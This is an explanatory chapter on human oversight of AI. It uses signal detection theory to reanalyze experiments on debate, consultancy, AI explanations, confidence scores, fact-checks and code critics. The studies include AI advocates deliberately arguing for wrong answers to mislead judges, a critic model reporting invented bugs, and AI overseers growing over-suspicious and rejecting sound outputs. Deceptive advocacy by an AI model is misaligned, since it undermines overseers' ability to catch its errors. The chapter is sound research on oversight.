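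## Debate and arguments for both sides

An argument against a particular output can give an overseer a reason to doubt that output, which a general warning can't. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which would give the advantage to the system arguing for the truth.

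Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one of two answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers normally assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. A consultant's argument for a wrong answer therefore counts as a flawed output, and the judge scores a hit when she picks the other answer.

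### Why debate raises the score

In a consultancy, the judge can lean toward whatever the advocate says. If her d′ is 1 and her c is 1, she accepts 93 percent of the right answers but also 69 percent of the wrong ones, so she is correct 62 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if she didn't lean. In a debate, both answers have an advocate, so a readiness to believe advocates helps both sides equally. She may still favor the answer she believed beforehand or the first speaker, which is why researchers often swap the order.

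Debate also raises the score of an unbiased judge. Each advocate's case gives her an impression of how wrong the answer it defends is. In a consultancy, she compares one impression with a fixed line that lies d′/2 from the center of each hump. She is correct with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. In a debate, she compares two impressions. They differ by d′ on average, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of √2, so she is correct with probability Φ(d′/√2).

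| d′ | Accept or reject, c = 1 | Accept or reject, c = 0 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 74% | 84% | 92% |

These figures are calculations from the theory, not experimental results. Debate could beat consultancy by 7 points with unbiased judges, or by 14 with trusting ones, even if judges were no better at assessing arguments in a debate. To compare the formats fairly, researchers should convert both scores to d′. For a debate, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct). For a consultancy, the calculation needs separate scores for consultants arguing for the right answer and those arguing for the wrong one.

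The extra points could come just from hearing two cases, without either advocate exposing the other's lies. That possibility matters for the theory behind debate, though an employer may not care where the points come from.

The calculation also assumes that each case in a debate is as informative as a consultant's. Researchers often keep the total length constant, which gives each debater half as many words as a consultant. If halving the text doubled the variance of the noise, a d′ of 1 would fall to 0.71, and the forced-choice score would drop back to 69 percent. So the bonus for an unbiased judge could be anywhere from nothing to the full 7 points, depending on how much less informative the shorter cases are.

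### Questions about stories the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. Experts had read a science-fiction story and could quote short passages from it. Judges answered a hard question about the story without reading it. They chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies (p = .04).

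Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40 percent of the time, so the judges' hit rate was 60 percent. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall score implies that judges chose correctly about 88 percent of the time with honest ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 12 percent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with AI advocates. Human judges answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate. The table converts the results of both studies.

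| Advocates | Consultancy: correct | d′ | c | Debate: correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | 74% | 1.43 | 0.46 | 84% | 1.41 |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | 80% | 1.77 | −0.24 | 78% | 1.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | 78% | 1.54 if c is 0 | unknown | 88% | 1.66 |

With human advocates, debate's 10-point advantage disappears after conversion to d′. With GPT-4 Turbo, the advantage shrinks to 0.12 in d′, assuming that judges did not lean toward the consultant. If they did lean that way, with a c of 0.5, their d′ in consultancies was about 1.74, which is higher than in debates.

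These estimates don't show that arguing back and forth is useless. For the human advocates, the 95 percent interval for the difference in d′ extends about 0.7 in either direction. Each debater also wrote roughly half as much as a consultant did, so an equal d′ means the judge learned as much from a shorter case. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

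Michael and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes also suggests that the second advocate contributes evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. The comparison was not fully controlled, however, because the consultancies began months after the first debates.

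GPT-4 gave the opposite result because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges rejected 87 percent of its wrong answers but also 26 percent of its right ones. They leaned toward rejecting what the consultant said, so there was no excess trust for debate to correct. This 2023 result is weak evidence about current models, which argue much better.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of making AI advocates more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, where wrong consultants gained more than right ones. A shift in the criterion alone could produce the consultancy result. If d′ stays at 1.5 while c rises from 0.5 to 1, wrong consultants persuade the judge 60 percent of the time instead of 40, while right consultants improve only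 from 89 to 96 percent. The judge's accuracy therefore falls from 75 to 68 percent.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones on many tasks. In one comparison, the AI chose which answer to defend, with or without an opponent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that adding an opponent brought no consistent gain in overall accuracy. Judges did better when the AI's answer was wrong and worse when it was right, as they would if the opponent had only made them more suspicious.

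### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people already had opinions about. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptical of vaccines and masks. They answered before and after hearing from one or two GPT-4o advocates over three rounds.

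Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right, agreed with the judge | 135 | 90% |
| Right, disagreed with the judge | 83 | 75% |
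| Wrong, agreed with the judge | 90 | 19% |
| Wrong, disagreed with the judge | 140 | 49% |

Across these rows, judges were correct in 183 of 218 sessions when the consultant was right and in 86 of 230 when the consultant was wrong. They therefore rejected 37 percent of wrong answers (the hit rate) and 16 percent of right ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.66. They leaned toward accepting the consultant's answer even when it contradicted their own (c = 0.34), and leaned much further when it matched (c = 1.07).

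A judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no bias for or against the consultant's answer would be correct 63 percent of the time in a consultancy and 68 percent in a forced choice. So removing the judges' trust in the consultant would add about 3 points to their 60 percent, and a second advocate would add about 5 more. That leaves only about 2 of the 10 points by which debate beat consultancy unexplained. Judges' d′ was 0.75 in debate and 0.67 in consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance.

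This breakdown probably overstates the effect of the forced-choice format. Part of the judges' d′ came from what they already knew about COVID-19, and adding a second advocate doesn't double that knowledge. The forced-choice bonus may therefore be less than 5 points, in which case debate itself would explain more of the gain.

The choice of judges could explain some of the remaining difference. All 68 participants judged consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and perhaps more capable.

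Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among skeptics. The paper emphasizes the larger figure, but the difference in benefit between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .13), so it is too early to say that debate helps one group more.

### Correcting mistakes or protecting right answers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a much stronger advocate, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper covers five experiments with 507 people. The 172 people in the main comparison chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They then saw a debate or a consultancy about the two statements and chose again.

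| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Started wrong, ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and the small decline with consultancy was not (p = 1.0). But the groups started 10 points apart, and the debate group began below chance, so it had more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose. If people starting at 51.3 percent had changed their minds at the same rates, debate would have raised their accuracy by about 12 points instead of 16. The final scores differ by 9 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −6 to 24, so they don't show by themselves that debate is better.

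The last two rows of the table account for the different starting points. Among people who started out right, 11 percent changed their minds in debates, compared with 44 percent in consultancies, but debate didn't correct a larger share of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues also found that people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (9 percent) than in consultancies (23 percent).

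This is roughly what would happen if judges tended to follow the consultant. A judge who always did so would change her answer whenever the consultant opposed it, about half the time, and would gain about as many right answers as she lost. The consultancy judges changed 43 percent of their answers and ended up close to 50 percent correct. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Carro and colleagues do not separate the results by which side the consultant took, so we can't calculate d′ and c.

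Debate didn't make people good at these questions either. They gave 53 correct answers out of 92 (57.6 percent), which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.27 and is not significantly better than guessing. Unlike in the story experiments, the debaters had no text to quote that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues had already found little benefit for AI judges on tasks without such a hidden source.

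Another 89 people saw a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers to related questions, partly because 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent in the main debate group. But the test of whether accuracy exceeded chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the interval for the difference between the two groups' final scores runs from −15 to 13 points. The benefit may have transferred fully, partly or not at all.

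Combining several people's votes looked more promising. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and counted the majority's answer, which was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debate. Individual participants in the experiments these voters came from were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63 percent of the time, so averaging out individual errors can account for the groups' higher accuracy. Discussing the question together did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

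### When the overseer knows the model's answer

Testing judges with consultants that are wrong half the time makes trusting the consultant look worse than it would be in most workplaces. If an assistant were wrong one time in ten, a judge who accepted all its answers would be right 90 percent of the time. If she instead judged debates without knowing which answer the assistant preferred, and did as well as Rahman's participants, she would be right 70 percent of the time.

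*Open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, is a tougher comparison for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids forcing the consultant to defend wrong answers, but its judges are AI models. Recchia and colleagues reported in 2025 that they knew of no study in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Their first experiment tested a simple addition to open consultancy, showing people the model's arguments for both answers.

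In that experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an initial probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then revised their probabilities. The researchers had tested the model on each question beforehand and chosen the questions so that it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. A random half also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

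People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. The average movement was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who started at 50 percent and moved by the average amount would end at 74 percent with the arguments and 83 percent without them.

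This looks like reduced deference. Overall, participants moved further toward the model's answer when it was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80), so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the arguments had improved it, that gap should have been wider among people who read the arguments than among people who didn't, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference (p = .48).

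The participants' final probabilities fit the same explanation. Their Brier score, which measures how far probabilities are from the truth, was worse with the arguments (0.376 against 0.329, p = .006). When a model is right three times out of four, trusting it less worsens a person's probabilities more often than it improves them.

However, the experiment can't rule out better discernment. The estimated effect on the gap was 0.25, and the p value implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 on either side. That margin is about as large as the gap between 1.51 and 0.80. Each participant also saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so there is little information about how well people recognized its mistakes.

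The accuracy results are hard to explain by reduced deference alone. Overall, people who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, and neither scored above the 75 percent they would have reached by always following the model. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who read the arguments were right more often (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

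The split between the groups appears only in a chart, but the other published figures allow a rough reconstruction. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Each group had 96 of these questions, so an ordinary test gives a p value below .001 only if the split is at least about 47 to 25. The people who read the arguments got only about 15 more answers right overall, so they can have lost only about 7 on the 288 questions where the model was right.

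| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, person right (hits) | 26% | 49% |
| Model right, person wrong (false alarms) | 17% | 19% |
| d′ | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If only the criterion had moved, raising hits from 26 to 49 percent would have raised false alarms to about 36 percent. The reconstruction suggests that reading both arguments improved people's discernment as well as making them less trusting. It relies on one exploratory test and on rounded figures, so it is much weaker evidence than a preregistered result. But it is a good reason not to conclude that the arguments only made people skeptical, even though people moved less toward the model's answer.

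The 72 hits may also overstate how well people spotted the model's errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the wrong answer when the researchers asked it beforehand but supported the right one during the conversation, so those participants may have been right because they trusted it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.

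It is also unclear why the arguments reduced trust. They may have contained useful evidence, or people may have realized that an AI that can argue for either answer deserves less confidence whichever one it gives. Having more to read before the conversation may also have had an effect.

### Separating two-sidedness from debate

A better experiment would include a group that reads a separate argument for each answer, without the advocates replying to each other. Recchia and colleagues note that Arnesen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024, called *double consultancy*, and found it the strongest alternative to debate that they examined. Comparing debate with double consultancy at the same word count would show whether the exchange itself helps or hearing both sides is enough. Another group could read a balanced account of the merits and faults of only the model's answer.

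Another proposal would apply signal detection theory within the debate. As the debate goes on, judges would rate how true each claim is and how confident they are, then choose a winner at the end. Researchers would use these ratings to calculate d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes true claims from misleading ones, and *meta-d′*, which measures how well her confidence distinguishes her correct ratings from her mistaken ones. These measures would show whether judges can recognize false claims, which the final verdict alone doesn't reveal.

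The method would take a lot of work, because someone would have to determine whether every claim is true. It would also miss a dishonest advocate who says only true things but leaves out the passage that settles the question. In the consultancies that Michael's judges got wrong, the most common problem was failing to extract such evidence. A judge could therefore rate every claim correctly, with a very high d′, and still choose the wrong answer.

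## Explanations, critiques and fact-checks supplied by AI

Besides staging a debate, an AI helper can explain an answer, report its confidence, check facts or point out a possible mistake. Such help improves discernment only if it differs between flawed and sound outputs. An explanation that sounds equally convincing in both cases can change how many outputs an overseer accepts, but it can't help her choose the right ones.

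### What a second source can add

Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.0 on her own, and a helper scores how suspicious each output looks with a d′ of 1.5. If their errors are unrelated and she gives each source the right weight, her d′ becomes

√(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80

She would be right 82 percent of the time on an even mix of flawed and sound outputs, compared with 69 percent alone and 77 percent if she just followed the helper. The weights don't have to be exact, since averaging the two impressions would give a d′ of 1.77.

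It matters more that the errors are unrelated. If the noise in the two sources is correlated at 0.5, the best possible d′ is 1.53, hardly better than the helper's own. A helper can also lower the overseer's d′, from 1.0 to 0.71 if its score is pure noise and she trusts it as much as her own impression.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. But in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, an early study by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that study's factual questions, however, they found that people were less likely to be right if they went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot. The successful participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on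 the rest, a strategy that works only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

Earlier research suggests that people shift their criterion toward an automated aid's verdict on each item, but by less than they should, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022). With the software described earlier, which flags 60 percent of flawed outputs and 10 percent of sound ones, an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 should move her criterion 1.63 toward rejecting when she sees a flag and 0.74 toward accepting when she doesn't. This would raise her overall d′ to 1.65. If she moved it only half as far each time, she would still reach 1.53.

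### Confidence that tracks errors

An AI helper that is often wrong can still be valuable if its confidence is low when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They express it as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

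An AI can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence helping anyone find its errors. One example is an AI that reports 66 percent confidence on every question and is right 66 percent of the time. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time on her own can do no better than 66 percent with this AI. She would do better with an AI that is right only 55 percent of the time but always signals its mistakes. She could take its answer when it is confident and use her own judgment on the other 45 percent of questions, which would make her right about 80 percent of the time.

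Most AI systems fall between these extremes. In Li and Steyvers's model, h is the person's accuracy, θ is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than she is. Her expected accuracy is

h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

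where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2

The first part covers questions she answers herself because the AI is too unsure. The second covers questions on which the AI is confident and right. Logit means log-odds, and Φ is again the inverse of z.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched short animations of colored dots and judged which of four colors was the most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. They were right 55 percent of the time before seeing the AI's answer. The table compares the formula's predictions for h = 0.55 with the results.

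| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Predicted accuracy with AI | Observed accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate, but people who used it did significantly better than people who used any of the AIs in the first three rows.

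These participants had ideal conditions for learning what the AI's confidence meant, because they completed 100 trials and saw the right answer after each. Overseers rarely get that much feedback. A confident AI may also make people careless. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment.

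The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond this division of labor. But nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes under this policy, so it would be a poor choice for an employer who needs oversight mainly to catch them.

### Explanations that justify an answer

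Chatbots usually justify their answers, whether right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of justification, including a balanced account of one answer's merits and faults. High school graduates judged answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

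Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an account of the answer's merits and faults. The d′ and c values below come from the published acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
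|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Merits and faults | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full trace improved discrimination as much as seeing the account of merits and faults did. People who saw the trace accepted 75 percent of right answers, compared with 60 percent in the answer-only group, and both groups accepted 54 percent of wrong ones. These rates don't support the contrast the paper draws, which is that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them and only the account of merits and faults improves discrimination. People who saw the trace were, however, more willing to accept answers in general than people who saw the account of merits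 and faults.

The paper's figures show that people given the summary accepted more right answers (66 percent) and fewer wrong ones (51 percent) than the answer-only group, although the paper says this happened only in the merits-and-faults condition.

However, none of these gains is established. Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind, so the standard error of each d′ is about 0.18. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 for the trace and is almost the same for merits and faults. The average gain across the four explanations is 0.33, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.72, which also includes zero. Explanations may well have helped these participants, but the experiment can't show which kind helped most.

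Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they called a full trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they didn't. Judging from the published figures, they found the trace helpful for about 62 percent of right answers and 51 percent of wrong ones. So a trace that seemed helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right, but participants appear to have treated it as strong evidence. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

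In Benk and Miller's word-set experiment, recommendations shifted the criterion without a detectable change in d′. Between the training phase and the test, people who got recommendations, with or without explanations, became readier to report a theme. The unaided group and the group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not. The evidence group averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, and its d′ improved most between the two phases.

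Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. This evidence is indirect, because it shows only that experts and novices had similar criteria overall. To show that they were equally susceptible, the researchers would have to compare how far recommendations moved each group.

### Evidence an overseer can check

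Source material may help more than a justification because the overseer can check the answer against it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be deceptive, such as the false claim that Joe Torre has the third-most wins of any manager in baseball history. Each participant judged ten true and ten false claims. Some saw only the claims, while others also saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), passages from Wikipedia, both, or two ChatGPT arguments, one for each side.

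ChatGPT judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. In the table, the signal is a claim that ChatGPT got wrong, so a hit means the participant judged such a claim correctly.

| What participants saw | Right when ChatGPT was wrong (hits) | Wrong when ChatGPT was right (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
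| Arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Si and colleagues report that seeing arguments for both sides made people rely less on ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they also did worse when it was right. A change in the criterion is enough to explain both results, since d′ was almost identical for one-sided explanations and arguments for both sides. People who saw both sides also couldn't simply defer to ChatGPT, because they weren't told which side it favored.

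d′ was highest when people saw the passages, with or without an explanation. With 16 people in each group, the standard errors are again about 0.18, so the passages were clearly better than the claim alone, but their advantage over ChatGPT's explanation could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same with explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages.

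Si and colleagues advise against relying on explanations when the stakes are high, because people believed so many wrong ones. This advice is reasonable if following a wrong verdict does more harm than rejecting a right one. If both errors are equally harmful, though, these participants trusted ChatGPT too little, because accepting every verdict would have made them right 78 percent of the time, more often than any of the five groups was.

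Adding the explanation to the passages barely raised d′, perhaps because ChatGPT had written it from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80 percent of the time when the search had found all the necessary evidence and 68 percent of the time when some was missing. People were also less accurate when evidence was missing, so the passages and the explanation tended to fail on the same claims.

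When people caught a wrong explanation, 41 percent of the time they did so by noticing that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. Recchia and colleagues also saw many successful participants find contradictions, and they warn that this will stop working with models that are wrong but consistent.

### Fact-checks and research guidance

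Fact-checks can be right most of the time and still fail to improve discernment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

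ChatGPT's wrong and unsure verdicts caused some of the harm. People believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Believing a headline more after an "unsure" verdict can be reasonable. If a fact-checker gives that verdict more often for true headlines than for false ones, the verdict is evidence that the headline is true. Readers need to know how often a fact-checker gives each verdict for true and for false headlines, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

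An AI can also suggest what to check and leave the checking to the overseer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually right. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written research questions, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

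The guidance didn't help. People who got it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others (p = .19). Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73 percent, and always following GPT-4 would have scored 75. The study's two highest scorers, at 90 and 88 percent, were among the ten without AI help, although two others in that group did very badly.

The guidance may even have reduced discernment slightly. Both groups moved equally far toward GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong, but the guided group moved less when it was right (p = .028). Blanket skepticism would have reduced the movement in both cases. But this analysis was exploratory, and the guided group was less accurate only in the first of two waves. In the second wave, participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and the two groups did equally well.

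Poor guidance is one likely explanation. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the research questions would point a nonexpert in a useful direction. Pursuing the others took time that people could have spent on their own ideas.

Researching GPT-4's answer also made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one a person verifies may seem to support the conclusion. An overseer would do better to look first for the statement the answer depends on.

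Recchia and colleagues had an AI system break answers into separate factual claims, check each one with web searches and combine the results into a verdict. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

### Keeping the judgments separate

Overseers sometimes use AI advice badly because they trust it too little. *Beyond AI advice* pools more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including DeVerna's headlines. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right and 20 percent where it was wrong.

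The paper compares this with a procedure in which a person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The table shows how each procedure resolved disagreements between the AI and the first person.

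| Who decides | Wrong AI answer rejected (hits) | Right AI answer rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's answer | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Second person, without seeing it | 47% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

According to the paper, advice does worse because people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and don't take enough of it. These averages suggest that taking too little advice accounts for most of the gap. The second person is barely better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but has no first answer to defend and so sides with the AI much more often. Siding with the AI more often helps because it was right in about 62 percent of disagreements.

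An employer could get much of the same benefit more cheaply. The rates imply that the first person settles about 52 percent of disagreements correctly and the second person about 62 percent. Always siding with the AI would do at least as well. The procedure also needs a second person for 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. It should be most useful where the second person is an expert, or where the AI isn't clearly more accurate than people.

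Explanations didn't reliably change how people used the advice. Four of the datasets included some participants who also got explanations, with 16 variations and more than 50,000 further decisions in total. The paper found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c.

### Pointing to possible errors

Other aids show the overseer where to look. In an experiment reported in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022), 187 people, mostly students, checked information that an AI had supposedly extracted from five résumés. For some of them, colors and lines connected each extracted item to its source in the résumé, and the display showed how certain the AI was. This group caught 93 percent of the errors, compared with 88 percent for people without these features.

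People caught 88 percent of the AI's errors when it made 5 in 50 items, and 94 percent when it made 20. Showing a few items at a time seemed to help when errors were rare, raising the share caught from 84 to 91 percent. People who see few errors may become more willing to accept items, which would explain why they miss a larger share of the errors.

Although Braun and colleagues base their hypotheses on signal detection theory, they report only hits, so the better display may have improved discernment or may have led people to mark more of everything as wrong. The display was also unrealistically informative, because the AI showed low certainty only on items that were wrong. The same team's later article, *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reports two experiments on similar tasks. Error detection was significantly affected by the information people got before the task in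 one experiment, and by how the display presented information during the task in the other.

An AI critic goes further and points out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Adding human reviewers therefore improved discernment over the critic alone.

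Invented bugs become a serious burden when most programs are sound. Suppose 5 percent of programs are flawed, and a critic reports a real bug in 80 percent of the flawed programs and an invented one in 30 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 programs, it reports 40 real bugs and 285 invented ones. A reviewer who believed every report would have a d′ of 1.37 and would wrongly reject 285 sound programs.

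A specific criticism has an advantage over a bare warning, though, because the reviewer can check it, perhaps by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. If she confirms 90 percent of the real bugs and mistakenly confirms 10 percent of the imaginary ones, she rejects 72 percent of flawed programs and only 3 percent of sound ones, for a d′ of 2.46. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the hard question of whether the whole program works with an easier one about a single line or input.

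This works only if the critic finds the important bugs. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly incorrect programs were wrong, even when they could write correct ones. Tests of critics also need to include sound programs. Counting the imaginary bugs that critics report in flawed programs isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects a flawed program for the wrong reason is still marked correct.

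AI systems that act as overseers can also become too suspicious. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, error detection stayed near its ceiling when models saw detailed accounts of supposed checks, but false alarms increased. The increase was largest in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58 to 96 percent, and slight in two Claude Opus models. The customer reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and the models cited this problem in about 60 percent of all their false alarms. Labeling the reviews reduced Qwen's false alarms, but they still rose from 25 to 65 percent as the accounts grew more detailed. Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation (94 on average) as when it correctly accepted one (95).

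## Whether a measured gain will hold in real oversight

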